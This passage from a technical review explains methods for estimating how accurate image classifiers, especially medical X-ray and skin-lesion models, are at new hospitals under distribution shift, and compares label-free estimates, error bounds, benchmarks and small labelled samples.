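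In the two-cue example, the bound works well when half the patients at the new hospital are ill. A critic that labels everyone healthy disagrees with the classifier on half of the old images and all of the new ones, a discrepancy of 50 points. Adding the ID error of 1% gives a maximum error of 51% before the allowance, and the actual error is 50%. But if only 10% of the new patients are ill, the actual error is 90%, and the true labels have a discrepancy of 89 points. The best critic based on the classifier's logits disagrees with the classifier only on images with the disease marker but without the medical sign. These make up 10.3% of old images and 74% of new ones, a discrepancy of 63.7 points. This is less than 89 points, so the assumption is false, and the bound fails because it gives a maximum error of only 64.7% before the allowance.

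The assumption also becomes less safe when developers use domain-adversarial training, which adjusts a network's features so that old and new images are hard to tell apart. A critic with discrepancy Δ could be used to tell them apart with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2 on an equal mix. Making the sources look alike therefore prevents the critic from finding a large discrepancy, whether or not the classifier has become more accurate. In Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, the bound based on logits held in only 75% of cases for networks trained this way, compared with 98.9% for other networks.

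### Two refinements of the error bound

Old and new images often overlap. When an image is equally common in both sets, the critic receives conflicting training signals, because disagreeing with the classifier on it raises both parts of the discrepancy by the same amount. This can make training unstable and produce a critic that disagrees more than necessary, which makes the bound too conservative.

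To address this, *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) uses a network to estimate the probability that each image comes from the new source. During the critic's training, the reward for disagreement on each new image is multiplied by this probability, so the critic gets little reward for disagreeing on new images that look like old ones.

ODD replaces one assumption of Dis² with two. Outside the region of overlap, the critic's discrepancy must still be at least as large as that of the true labels. Within the region, the classifier must disagree with the true labels no more often on the new source than on the old one. Like Dis², ODD assumes that the same labelling rule applies at both sources, which rules out concept shift.

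CIFAR-10.1 gives reason for caution about the assumption made for overlapping images. Networks could barely distinguish its images from the original ones, so nearly all the new images would seem to overlap with the originals, yet every classifier was less accurate on the new set. Images that a network cannot distinguish by source may still differ in how hard they are to classify.

The second refinement concerns how the critic learns to disagree. Training requires a smooth measure of error, because a plain count of disagreements does not show which small change to the weights would help. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, the measures used for Dis² and ODD can produce a critic that misses the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data. The bound may then be higher than the classifier's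 actual accuracy.

The problem arises for images that are somewhat more common at the new source than at the old one. The discrepancy is larger if the critic disagrees on such an image, but with ten classes, training with the Dis² measure makes the critic agree whenever the image is between 0.56 and 1 times as common at the old source as at the new one.

This happens because the measure compares the critic's logit for the classifier's chosen label with the average of the critic's other logits, although the critic disagrees if any one of them is higher. Suppose there are four classes, and the critic's logits are 2 for the chosen label and 3, 0 and 0 for the others. The critic disagrees, and its penalty is ln(1 + e¹) = 1.31. If the logit for the chosen label is 0.1 and the others are all 0, the critic agrees, but its penalty is lower, at ln(1 + e^0.1) = 0.74.

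Marchant and colleagues propose the penalty −ln(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for the chosen label. The critic that disagrees now correctly gets a lower penalty (0.29) than the one that agrees (0.31). Across 130 combinations of shift and model, their version found the larger discrepancy in almost 80%. Its bounds were also more reliable, but when the researchers set a very low target failure probability, the bounds from both versions still failed more often than the target.

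### Invariance under image changes

Some methods alter each new image, for example by rotating it or removing its colour, and check whether the classifier's prediction stays the same. If predictions often change, the classifier is probably relying on unstable features of the images. Another approach trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated. The developer knows the correct rotation, so accuracy on this task can help estimate accuracy on the main task without labels.

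As with the nuclear norm, turning these scores into accuracy estimates requires labelled results from other sources. The scores are also useful only if wrong predictions tend to be unstable. A hospital marker may still be visible after a small rotation or change of colour, in which case a classifier that relies on it would make the same wrong prediction each time and seem reliable.

### Learning where the classifier makes errors

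ATC applies one threshold to all classes, although a confidence of 90% may be more reliable for some classes than for others. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses labelled validation images to learn which combinations of logits tend to accompany correct predictions.

Their method places a number of anchors among the logits. Each anchor has a position, a strength and a rate at which its influence fades with distance. A positive strength raises the estimated chance that a nearby prediction is correct, and a negative one lowers it. For an image with logits z, the chance is

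P(correct) = sigmoid(sum over anchors of strength × exp(−rate² × distance²))

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. If an image is affected only by one anchor with strength 3 and rate 1, its estimate is 95% at the anchor itself and 75% at a distance of 1. Training adjusts all the anchors to match the correct and incorrect predictions on the validation images. The estimated accuracy is the average of these probabilities over the new images.

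If no anchor has much influence on an image, the formula gives about 50% because it has little information to use. Liu and colleagues replace this value with the chance rate, which is 10% for ten classes. This makes the estimate more conservative for unfamiliar predictions, but the true accuracy on those images could be anything.

Liu and colleagues use logits because the softmax discards information. For example, adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But their distance measure discards information too. It depends on the angle between two lists of logits and does not depend on their magnitude, so the logits (2, 0) and (20, 0) get the same estimate, even though the softmax gives the first a confidence of 88% and the second almost 100%.

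The method corrects for errors that occur in the validation images, such as a class the classifier tends to predict too confidently. It assumes that the same logits mean the same chance of being right on images from the new source. A shortcut that almost always works on the validation images breaks this assumption, as it does for ATC.

### A foundation model as a second opinion

The methods so far rely on the classifier itself or on networks trained on the same data, which may share its mistakes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add a foundation model trained on much broader data. They use CLIP or a similar model, SigLIP, without fine-tuning. Their method, FRAP, has four steps:

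1. The foundation model compares each new image with a caption for every class. Its raw similarity scores are so close together that they would give almost equal probabilities to all classes. FRAP therefore applies temperature scaling, choosing the temperature that brings the foundation model's probabilities as close as possible to the classifier's.
2. It averages the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
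3. It scores each image by multiplying the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged probability for that class and adding up the results. A low score means that the classifier is unsure or that the foundation model disagrees with it.
4. It sets a threshold on labelled validation images and counts new images at or below it as errors, as in ATC.

Suppose a classifier gives a patient a 95% probability of being ill. If the foundation model gives 80%, the averaged probability is 88% and the score is 0.84. If the foundation model gives 20%, the average falls to 61% and the score to 0.60. With a threshold of 0.7, FRAP would count the second prediction as an error, even though the classifier was equally confident in both. In the two-cue example, a foundation model that had not learned to associate the marker with disease could expose the mistake this way.

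The foundation model's predictions are useful only if it can recognise the classes and makes different errors from the classifier. A general model such as CLIP may be poor at recognising pneumonia, and a medical one may have learned the same shortcut as the classifier. For example, chest drains influenced MedSigLIP's detection of pneumothorax. The first step can also make the foundation model too confident, because it matches the model's confidence to that of a classifier that may be overconfident on new images.

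The choice of foundation model also affects how accurate the estimates are. In tests by Li and colleagues, the average error was 6.53 points with CLIP and 7.32 with SigLIP, compared with 6.72 for COTT, which uses no foundation model.

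## How well the label-free estimates work

FRAP and COTT have average errors of about 7 percentage points, but such an average can include some estimates that are nearly exact and others that are useless. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten label-free methods on 29 OOD datasets, 27 of images and two of text, to see where the methods work. The benchmark includes 1,444 trained models, including 109 publicly available ImageNet networks of different designs. For datasets with several sources, the researchers trained models on some sources and tested on the others. For three datasets with known shortcuts, they tested only on the subgroup that is hardest for models.

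### Ranking models on 29 datasets

Some methods, such as the nuclear norm, produce a score instead of an estimated accuracy. Yu and colleagues therefore checked whether each method put the models in the right order. They used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank by estimate and its rank by true accuracy. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. They called a method effective on a dataset if ρ was above 0.7.

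| New images | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, artificial corruptions | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 5 |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, tissue from a new hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.668 | 2 |
| TerraInc, wildlife cameras | 0.370 | 0.422 | −0.062 | 0 |
| CelebA, hardest subgroup | 0.392 | 0.162 | −0.825 | 0 |
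| CheXpert, hardest subgroup | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.853 | 1 |

Agreement, ATC and COTT were among the best methods overall. Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19 and COTT on 18. Earlier papers often reported correlations above 0.95, but many compared only models of the same design, which is an easier test.

Yu and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that current methods do well on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. Nine methods were effective on NICO++, where the backgrounds of real photographs change, and ATC reached 0.964 on the FMoW satellite images. Only two methods were effective on TinyImageNet-C, which is synthetic.

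The near-perfect results on ImageNet-V2 are also less useful than they look, because ranking models by ID accuracy alone gives almost the right order. ODP-Bench doesn't include this ranking among its ten methods, so it doesn't show how much they improve on it.

Meta-distribution energy had strongly negative correlations on datasets where the other methods did well, such as −0.832 on CIFAR-10-C. Its score may run in the opposite direction from the other methods' scores. Reversing it would make the method effective on CIFAR-10-C but would change its correlation on CheXpert from 0.535 to −0.535.

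### Why shortcuts can reverse the order

Noise or blur makes every class harder to recognise, so a network's confidence tends to fall along with its accuracy. A shortcut can keep confidence high while accuracy falls, as in the two-cue example. In CelebA, networks classify people as blond or not blond, and most blond people in the training images are women. Yu and colleagues explain that networks therefore confidently label blond men as not blond. The more a network relies on a person's sex, the more confident and less accurate it can be on blond men.

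Optimal transport has a second problem with these test sets, because nearly all the images in a subgroup have the same correct label. Suppose 15% of the people in the reference data are blond, and the test images all show blond men. Network A labels 80% of them blond and network B labels 20% blond, both with near certainty. Optimal transport counts the gap between each share and the expected 15% as error, so it estimates an accuracy of 100 − 65 = 35% for A and 100 − 5 = 95% for B. Their true accuracies are 80% and 20%. This probably explains much of COTT's −0.825 on CelebA.

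A control experiment on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, supports the shortcut explanation. Yu and colleagues estimated accuracy separately for each of the seven PACS categories, using five methods that do not need a mix of labels. Each category is also a subgroup, but it lacks a strong misleading cue. The average correlation was between 0.637 and 0.786 in every category, and ATC's was between 0.737 and 0.878. On the CheXpert subgroup, four of the same five methods had correlations between −0.472 and −0.786, and ATC's was close to zero.

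Testing on a single category therefore does not by itself make these five methods fail. The control did not include optimal transport, so it does not test the problem with class shares. PACS also differs from CheXpert in ways other than lacking a strong shortcut, so the comparison is good evidence but not proof.

### Correct order, wrong accuracy

A method can rank models perfectly and still estimate every accuracy wrongly. If three classifiers have true accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and a method estimates 80%, 90% and 100%, the rank correlation is 1 but every estimate is 20 points too high. Estimates can also be close to the true accuracies but in the wrong order. If the true accuracies are 81%, 82% and 83%, and the estimates are 83%, 82% and 81%, the rank correlation is −1 although no estimate is off by more than 2 points.

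On FMoW's real images, COTT had a rank correlation of 0.955 in ODP-Bench, but Li and colleagues, who developed FRAP, found that its estimates were off by 8.8 points on average for their own networks. ATC had nearly the same rank correlation and was off by 2.6 points. The error was larger outside image classification, when Liu and colleagues used ATC on a network that classifies scientific papers in a citation graph. Across publication years, ATC's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with true accuracy but were off by about 20 points.

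A developer choosing between classifiers needs the right order, while a hospital deciding whether one classifier is good enough needs the accuracy itself.

### Errors in percentage points

The table gives average absolute errors on natural shifts from two studies that reran the older methods, Liu and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2026).

| New images | Study | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | COT |
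|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Liu and colleagues | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| New ImageNet photographs | Li and colleagues | 5.8 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Liu and colleagues | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | Liu and colleagues | 8.0 | 7.8 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | Li and colleagues | 11.5 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| FMoW | Li and colleagues | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
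| Office-31, new source | Liu and colleagues | 38.7 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 11.4 |

ATC's estimates were very accurate on ImageNet-V2 but too inaccurate to be useful on Office-31, which has images of office objects from three sources. The error on Office-31 was 41.6 points, which could turn a true accuracy of 50% into an estimate above 90%.

The same method can also have very different errors on similar images. ATC was off by 1 to 5 points on new CIFAR-10 images in one study and by 12 points in the study by Li and colleagues. The networks are a likely reason, because Li and colleagues averaged over copies saved at different stages of training, and all four methods in the table were off by 11 to 12 points on those copies. An error published for one set of networks therefore doesn't reliably predict the error for another.

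Small differences between methods mean little for the same reason. FRAP's lead over COTT was only 0.2 points. When Li and colleagues used a fixed temperature for SigLIP instead of fitting one, FRAP's average error fell from 7.32 to 5.65 points. When they replaced the foundation model with random predictions, the error was 8.10 points, slightly below ATC's 8.45. ALSA, the method of Liu and colleagues, had an error of only 7.8 points on Office-31. Its error on ImageNet-V2 was lower, at 3.2 points, but that was about four times ATC's.

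### Estimates that are usually too high

For safety, the direction of an error matters as much as its size. Mishra and Liu measured both, mostly on image datasets. The table leaves out networks trained to make old and new images look alike.

| Method | Average error, points | Estimates at or below the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% |
| DoC | 10.5 | 16% |
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% |
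| COT | 7.0 | 25% |
| ODD bound, using logits | 11.9 | 93% |
| Dis² bound, using logits | 15.3 | 99% |

ATC overestimated accuracy in 71% of cases, by 8.2 points on average. A hospital that requires 80% accuracy therefore can't safely accept a classifier just because ATC estimates its accuracy at 83%.

The two error bounds, Dis² and ODD, are much safer, but anyone relying on them would reject many good classifiers. Dis² has an error of 15.3 points, so it would give a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% a lower limit of about 75%. ODD is closer to the true accuracy, but about 7% of its bounds were too high, although the researchers had set the allowed failure rate at 1%. Using the network's internal features instead of its logits made nearly all the bounds valid but left them 25 to 28 points from the true accuracy.

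### Estimates for medical images

The most relevant recent test for hospitals uses photographs of skin lesions. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on one public collection with seven types of lesion and tested it on seven collections from other institutions. The raw average confidence was off by 20.8 points. Temperature scaling on the original validation images reduced the error to 11.0 points.

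Their own tool, MOVAL, adjusts confidence separately for each predicted class and combines several estimators. Across the skin lesions and two versions of CIFAR with artificial corruptions, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. For each task, the researchers chose a different combination from the estimators that did well, so these results may be somewhat optimistic.

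Accuracy is often not the most important measure in medicine. In one of the outside collections, 99% of the lesions are harmless moles, so a classifier that called every lesion a mole would be 99% accurate without identifying any other type. Doctors also need to know a classifier's sensitivity, the share of lesions of a given type that it finds. MOVAL's estimates of sensitivity on the outside skin images were off by 23.0 points on average, and ATC's by 24.9. Neither method is accurate enough to show whether a classifier would miss too many melanomas.

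Accuracy estimates can also be far off when class frequencies change. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. ATC was off by 4.1 points when the test images covered all ten classes equally, but by 23.1 points when they came only from the two rarest. Setting a separate threshold for each class reduced the larger error to 15.7 points.

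### Choosing between X-ray models

Ranking models for a new hospital may be easier than estimating their accuracy. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, ranked six foundation models by how well they would detect pneumonia at a Spanish hospital. They used labelled X-rays from one of three American collections and unlabelled ones from the new hospital:

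1. Sort the new X-rays by the model's predicted probability of pneumonia and divide them into groups of equal size.
2. Label a whole group "no pneumonia", add real pneumonia cases from the old source, and train a simple classifier on the mixture.
3. Label the same group "pneumonia", add real cases without pneumonia, and train a second classifier.
4. Test both classifiers on held-out images from the old source.

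If the group contains only one class, one classifier learned from correct labels and does much better than the other, but if the group is mixed, the two classifiers perform about equally. A model therefore gets a high score if it separates the new X-rays into groups with a clear majority class.

When the researchers first trained a small network on each model's features, the rank correlation with true AUROC was 0.943 for all three collections, meaning that one neighbouring pair of the six models was in the wrong order in each. Ranking the models by AUROC on held-out images from the old source gave 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829, so the more complicated method was better for only one collection. Its advantage was clearer when labels were scarce. With 100 held-out images from the NIH, its correlation averaged 0.911, compared with 0.749 for the simple ranking.

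This success is consistent with the failures on CheXpert in ODP-Bench, where the test set was a single difficult subgroup. Larrea and colleagues studied one disease and one new hospital. They also selected the Spanish X-rays so that pneumonia was as common as in the old source, which a hospital without labels could not do.

### Checks before relying on an estimate

A developer with labelled images from several sources can test the estimation method. With four hospitals, the developer trains a classifier on three, estimates its accuracy at the fourth without using that hospital's labels, and then compares the estimate with the true accuracy. The developer repeats this with each hospital held out in turn. If the four estimates are off by 2, 3, 4 and 15 points, an error of 15 points at a fifth hospital is plausible. The test can't detect a shortcut that works at all four hospitals and fails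 at the fifth.

Developers can also compare several estimates. Li and colleagues treat strong disagreement between confidence scores as a sign of a severe shift. But their scores all come from the same logits, so a shortcut that makes the classifier confident can make them all wrong at once. It is better to compare methods with different assumptions. In the two-cue example, the estimates from ATC and optimal transport were about 46 points apart, and the developer would have seen from that gap that something was wrong.

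Li and colleagues recommend a manual review or more labels when the estimated accuracy is below the required level, when the scores disagree, or when the predicted mix of classes differs greatly from the mix in the validation data. They also say their method needs the old and new sources to use the same labelling rules and serve similar patients.

For more severe shifts, they advise labelling a small sample from the new source. With 100 independent images and a true accuracy of 80%, the accuracy estimate has a standard error of 4 points and an average error of about 3.2 points, less than half of ATC's average error in the tests by Mishra and Liu.

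## Measuring accuracy on held-out sources with labels

Developers with labelled images from several sources can withhold one source from training and test the classifier on it. Leave-one-source-out testing does this with each source in turn. It is grouped cross-validation in which each fold contains all the images from one hospital, camera or website.

### Leave-one-source-out testing

With images from five hospitals, the procedure is:

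1. Set aside all the images from one hospital.
2. Train a classifier on the other four, using only those four to choose its settings.
3. Measure its accuracy on the fifth hospital.
4. Repeat until every hospital has been the test hospital once.
5. Report all five scores, then train the final classifier on all five hospitals.

The final classifier is not tested. It is trained on data from one more hospital than the tested classifiers were, so it may be slightly more accurate at a new hospital than their scores suggest.

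In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) compared leave-one-source-out testing with random folds on 103,438 ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources. ECGs are signals rather than images, but the two tests work in the same way. The researchers withheld one source, used each method on the other four to estimate how well a model would do on the withheld source, and then measured the true result. For a ResNet, random folds overestimated the AUROC by 0.112 on average, while the leave-one-source-out estimates were 0.006 too low.

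The near-zero average error results partly from the design. Each source served once as the final test and also helped produce the estimates for the other four, so an unusually hard source lowered both the average estimate and the average test score. Individual estimates could still be far off, as the ResNet's errors had a standard deviation of 0.137, slightly more than with random folds.

Results on images can vary just as much between sources. *Evaluation of vision transformers and vision foundation models for sperm morphology analysis* (2026) held out each of three image collections in turn. The best model was a fine-tuned DINOv2 network every time, but its AUROC was 0.928 on one collection, 0.844 on another and 0.654 on the third.

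### A prediction interval for the next hospital

Suppose the five held-out hospitals give accuracies of 91%, 84%, 79%, 88% and 63%. The mean is 81%, but a sixth hospital needs to know how far its own result might be from that mean. A 95% prediction interval is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where k is the number of hospitals, s is the standard deviation of their accuracies, and t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Here s is 11.0 points and t is 2.776, so the margin is 2.776 × 11.0 × √1.2 = 33.5 points. The interval runs from about 47% to the ceiling of 100%. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is narrower, from 67% to 95%, but it describes the average over many hospitals and not the result at the next one.

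Extra images from each hospital barely narrow the prediction interval. With 1,000 independent images per hospital, the random error in each score is about 1.2 points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 11 points between hospitals. Collecting 100,000 images per hospital would reduce the margin only from 33.5 to about 33.3 points. Adding hospitals narrows the interval more, as the table shows for the same standard deviation.

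| Hospitals tested | Margin of the 95% prediction interval, points |
|---|---|
| 3 | 54.8 |
| 5 | 33.5 |
| 10 | 26.2 |
| 20 | 23.6 |
| No limit | 21.6 |

The margin never falls below 21.6 points because the hospitals really do differ.

The formula assumes that the tested hospitals are a random sample of those that will use the classifier, and that accuracy across hospitals follows a normal distribution. Both assumptions are doubtful. Large teaching hospitals supply many of the public datasets, so they are probably overrepresented in the sample. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and a shortcut that works at most hospitals may fail badly at a few, which would give the distribution a long lower tail. The five classifiers' scores are also not fully independent, because the classifiers share most of their training images.

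Five results are too few to check the shape of the distribution. A developer who had tested only the first four hospitals would have calculated an interval starting at 67%, and the fifth hospital's 63% would have fallen below it. Applying the formula to the logits of the five accuracies, which keeps the limits between 0% and 100%, gives an interval from 37% to 97%. This lower limit differs by 10 points from the one calculated on the accuracies themselves.

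A developer can make a weaker claim without assuming that accuracy is normally distributed across hospitals. If the sixth hospital is no different in kind from the other five, each of the six is equally likely to have the lowest accuracy, so the chance that the sixth falls below 63%, the lowest of the first five, is about one in six. The developer would have to test 19 hospitals to bring the chance of a new lowest score at the next hospital down to 5%.

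### A small labelled sample from the new hospital

A hospital can label a random sample of its own images to estimate a classifier's accuracy there, rather than predict it from results at other hospitals. With 200 images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 5.5 points either way. Halving that margin takes 800 images.

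The images should be a random sample of those the classifier will be used on, with one image per patient, and the people labelling them should not see its predictions. Leaving out images that are hard to label would probably make the accuracy look too high.

A sample large enough to measure accuracy may be too small to measure sensitivity. If 10% of the 200 patients are ill, only 20 images show the disease, and a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 17.5 percentage points. The hospital can look for more confirmed cases to measure sensitivity, but it must then weight them correctly when it calculates overall accuracy.

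### Choosing which images to label

Active testing gets more information from the same number of labels by choosing images on which the classifier is likely to be wrong. This produces too many errors in the sample, so the calculation has to give them less weight. If the hospital makes M independent draws from a pool of N images, and q_i is the probability of choosing image i at each draw, then

estimated error rate = (1/M) × sum over the draws of e_i / (N × q_i)

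where e_i is 1 if the classifier is wrong about the image and 0 if it is right. Random error is smallest, on average, when q_i is proportional to √p_i, where p_i is the chance that the classifier is wrong about image i. In practice, p_i is an estimate, often from the classifier's confidence.

Suppose the classifier is unsure about half of the images and wrong on 36% of them, and is confident about the other half and wrong on 4%. Its overall error rate is 20%. The square roots are 0.6 and 0.2, so the hospital draws unsure images three times as often. Of 200 draws, about 150 come from the unsure half and contain 54 errors, and 50 come from the confident half and contain 2. A plain count would give an error rate of 56/200 = 28%. With the weights, each error in the unsure half counts as 2/3 and each error in the confident half counts as 2:

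(54 × 2/3 + 2 × 2) / 200 = 20%

The margin is 4.8 points instead of 5.5, about what 267 random images would give.

Poor values of p_i make the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average provided that every image the classifier might get wrong has some chance of selection. If a shortcut caused confident mistakes, so that the confident half had the 36% error rate and the unsure half had the 4% rate, the margin would grow to 8.0 points, wider than with random sampling. Drawing part of the sample at random limits this risk.

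### Combining labels with predictions

Prediction-powered inference uses the unlabelled images as well. It starts from a label-free estimate and corrects it with a small random sample of labels:

estimated accuracy = average of g over the unlabelled images + average of (c − g) over the labelled images

Here c is 1 if the classifier is right about an image and 0 if it is wrong, and g is a guess at c that needs no label. For example, g could be the classifier's confidence, or it could be 1 when a stronger model agrees with the classifier and 0 when it does not. With N unlabelled and n labelled images, the variance of the estimate is

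Var(g)/N + Var(c − g)/n

The second average removes any overall bias in g. At the hospital in the two-cue example, average confidence was 97.9% but accuracy was 50%. In a random sample of 200 labelled images, the classifier would be right on about 100, so the correction would be about −48 points. The estimate would be close to 50%, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

In that example the unlabelled images barely improve the precision, because confidence hardly varies between right and wrong predictions. A better guess at which predictions are right helps much more. Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy, and the hospital guesses that a prediction is right if a stronger model agrees with it and wrong otherwise. If 95% of these guesses are correct, and the mistaken ones are split evenly between right and wrong predictions, adding 10,000 unlabelled images to 200 labelled ones cuts the margin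 from 5.5 to 3.2 points. The hospital would need about 600 labelled images to get that margin from labels alone.

A guess that is unrelated to the truth makes the estimate worse. If g were 1 for a random 80% of images, the margin would be about 7.9 points. Developers can guard against this by multiplying g by a weight in both averages and using the labelled images to choose the weight. A weight of zero gives the estimate from labels alone.

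The method assumes that the labelled images are a random sample from the same population as the unlabelled ones, and that the labels are correct. The method would fail if, for instance, the labelled images came from an old scanner and the unlabelled ones from its replacement. Unlike every label-free method, it doesn't need an assumption about the type of distribution shift.

### Estimating the loss from shuffled images

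Some developers have no images at all from outside their own hospital. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose estimating external performance by measuring how much a network can learn from shortcuts alone:

1. Train a network in the usual way and measure its AUROC on held-out patients from the same source.
2. Shuffle the pixels within every image at random. This destroys the anatomy and keeps only the number of pixels at each brightness level.
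3. Train a new network of the same design on the shuffled images and measure its AUROC on shuffled test images.
4. Calculate: estimated external AUROC = normal AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5.

No doctor could diagnose a patient from shuffled pixels, so Ong Ly and colleagues attribute any performance above 0.5 in step 3 to a shortcut, such as a difference in contrast between two scanners. They assume that the shortcut will not work elsewhere.

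They tested the method on 13 datasets from 207,487 patients, covering X-rays, CT scans, ECGs, lung sounds and hospital discharge notes. The table shows some of the comparisons.

| Training source | External source | Normal AUROC | Shuffled AUROC | Estimated external AUROC | Measured external AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
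| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Diagnostic lung CT | CT for planning radiotherapy | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| German ECGs | Russian ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Ong Ly and colleagues say that the estimates are within 4% of the measured results on average, but overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average. The mean absolute error across the 11 comparisons is 0.046, and the ECG estimate is off by 0.18. On average, the estimates are still much better than assuming that the normal AUROC will hold elsewhere, which is off by 0.17. However, guessing 0.70 for every external dataset would have been off by only 0.056. That guess uses hindsight, but it is nearly as accurate as the method, so the study is weak evidence that the method can tell which models will transfer well.

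The method misses any shortcut that leaves the brightness counts unchanged, such as the position of a patient's shoulders. It also penalises real signs of disease that change those counts, such as fluid that whitens the lungs. It gives the same estimate for every external hospital, although the NIH-trained network described in the first section did well on Spanish images and barely better than guessing on Stanford ones. A low estimate is a useful warning about a dataset, but it can't replace a test at the hospital that will use the classifier.

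### Whether heat maps flag errors at a new hospital

Even a classifier with acceptable average accuracy makes mistakes, and vendors often show a heat map, called a saliency map, beside each prediction so that doctors can notice when the network relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether these maps help identify wrong predictions. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays, then tested both on images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network produced 303,768 predictions of whether an X-ray showed a given finding.

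The researchers scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = share of the map's total heat inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of a map's heat, the map scores 1.6, while a uniform map scores 1. They then measured how well this score and the network's confidence each separated correct positive predictions from false alarms. The table gives the AUROCs for DenseNet-121, with confidence measured as the distance from the decision threshold.

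| Hospital | Confidence | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment to a confidence-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

The combined detector did worse in Hanoi because the researchers had fitted it on NIH images. On the NIH images, among predictions with similar confidence, those with maps more concentrated on the chest were wrong slightly more often, while in Hanoi they were wrong less often. For both networks and all three sites, the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment to the NIH-fitted detector.

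False alarms usually had maps as plausible as those of correct predictions. This is expected for a shortcut such as a chest drain, which lies inside the chest and so gives a high enrichment score. A map centred on the chest is therefore no reason to trust a prediction. Heat maps may still be useful to a reader, since the study did not test other ways of summarising them or how radiologists would use them.

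Confidence was a better but still modest signal. Keeping only the more confident half of DenseNet-121's positive predictions in Hanoi lowered the share that were false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%.

Chapagai and colleagues also found that a decision threshold chosen at one hospital can fail at another. With thresholds chosen on NIH images, DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. Its AUROC for edema at Stanford was still 0.83, so it ranked patients reasonably well but scored nearly all those with edema below the threshold. A small labelled sample from the new hospital would reveal this failure and let the hospital choose a new threshold. The hospital would then need separate labelled images to measure how well that threshold works.

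### What a test at one outside hospital can miss

External validation means testing a finished model on labelled data from an institution, such as a hospital, that supplied no training data. A result from one outside hospital is not enough to estimate how much accuracy varies between hospitals.

Even one hospital can give several answers. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, trained a network to detect COVID-19 on 300 X-rays from one Spanish hospital, all taken with the same model of Fujifilm machine. They then tested it at a second hospital that used three machines:

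| Machine at the second hospital | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same Fujifilm model | 0.098 |
| Carestream | 0.189 |
| General Electric | 0.335 |

On the General Electric images, the network did no better than guessing. Each test set had only 94 images, and the patients differed between machines, so the exact differences in performance are uncertain. But a validation study using only the Fujifilm images would have missed most of the problem.

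The shortcut may also work at an outside hospital, as patient positioning did in the COVID-19 datasets that DeGrave and colleagues studied. Testing at more hospitals helps only if the shortcut fails at some of them. Developers who suspect a particular cue can look for images where it points to the wrong answer, such as X-rays of untreated pneumothorax without a chest drain.

A good result can also go out of date. If the second Spanish hospital replaced its Fujifilm machine with the General Electric one, it could learn little about the classifier's new accuracy from an earlier test on Fujifilm images. Hospitals can check whether accuracy has changed by labelling a new random sample periodically and whenever they change equipment or procedures.

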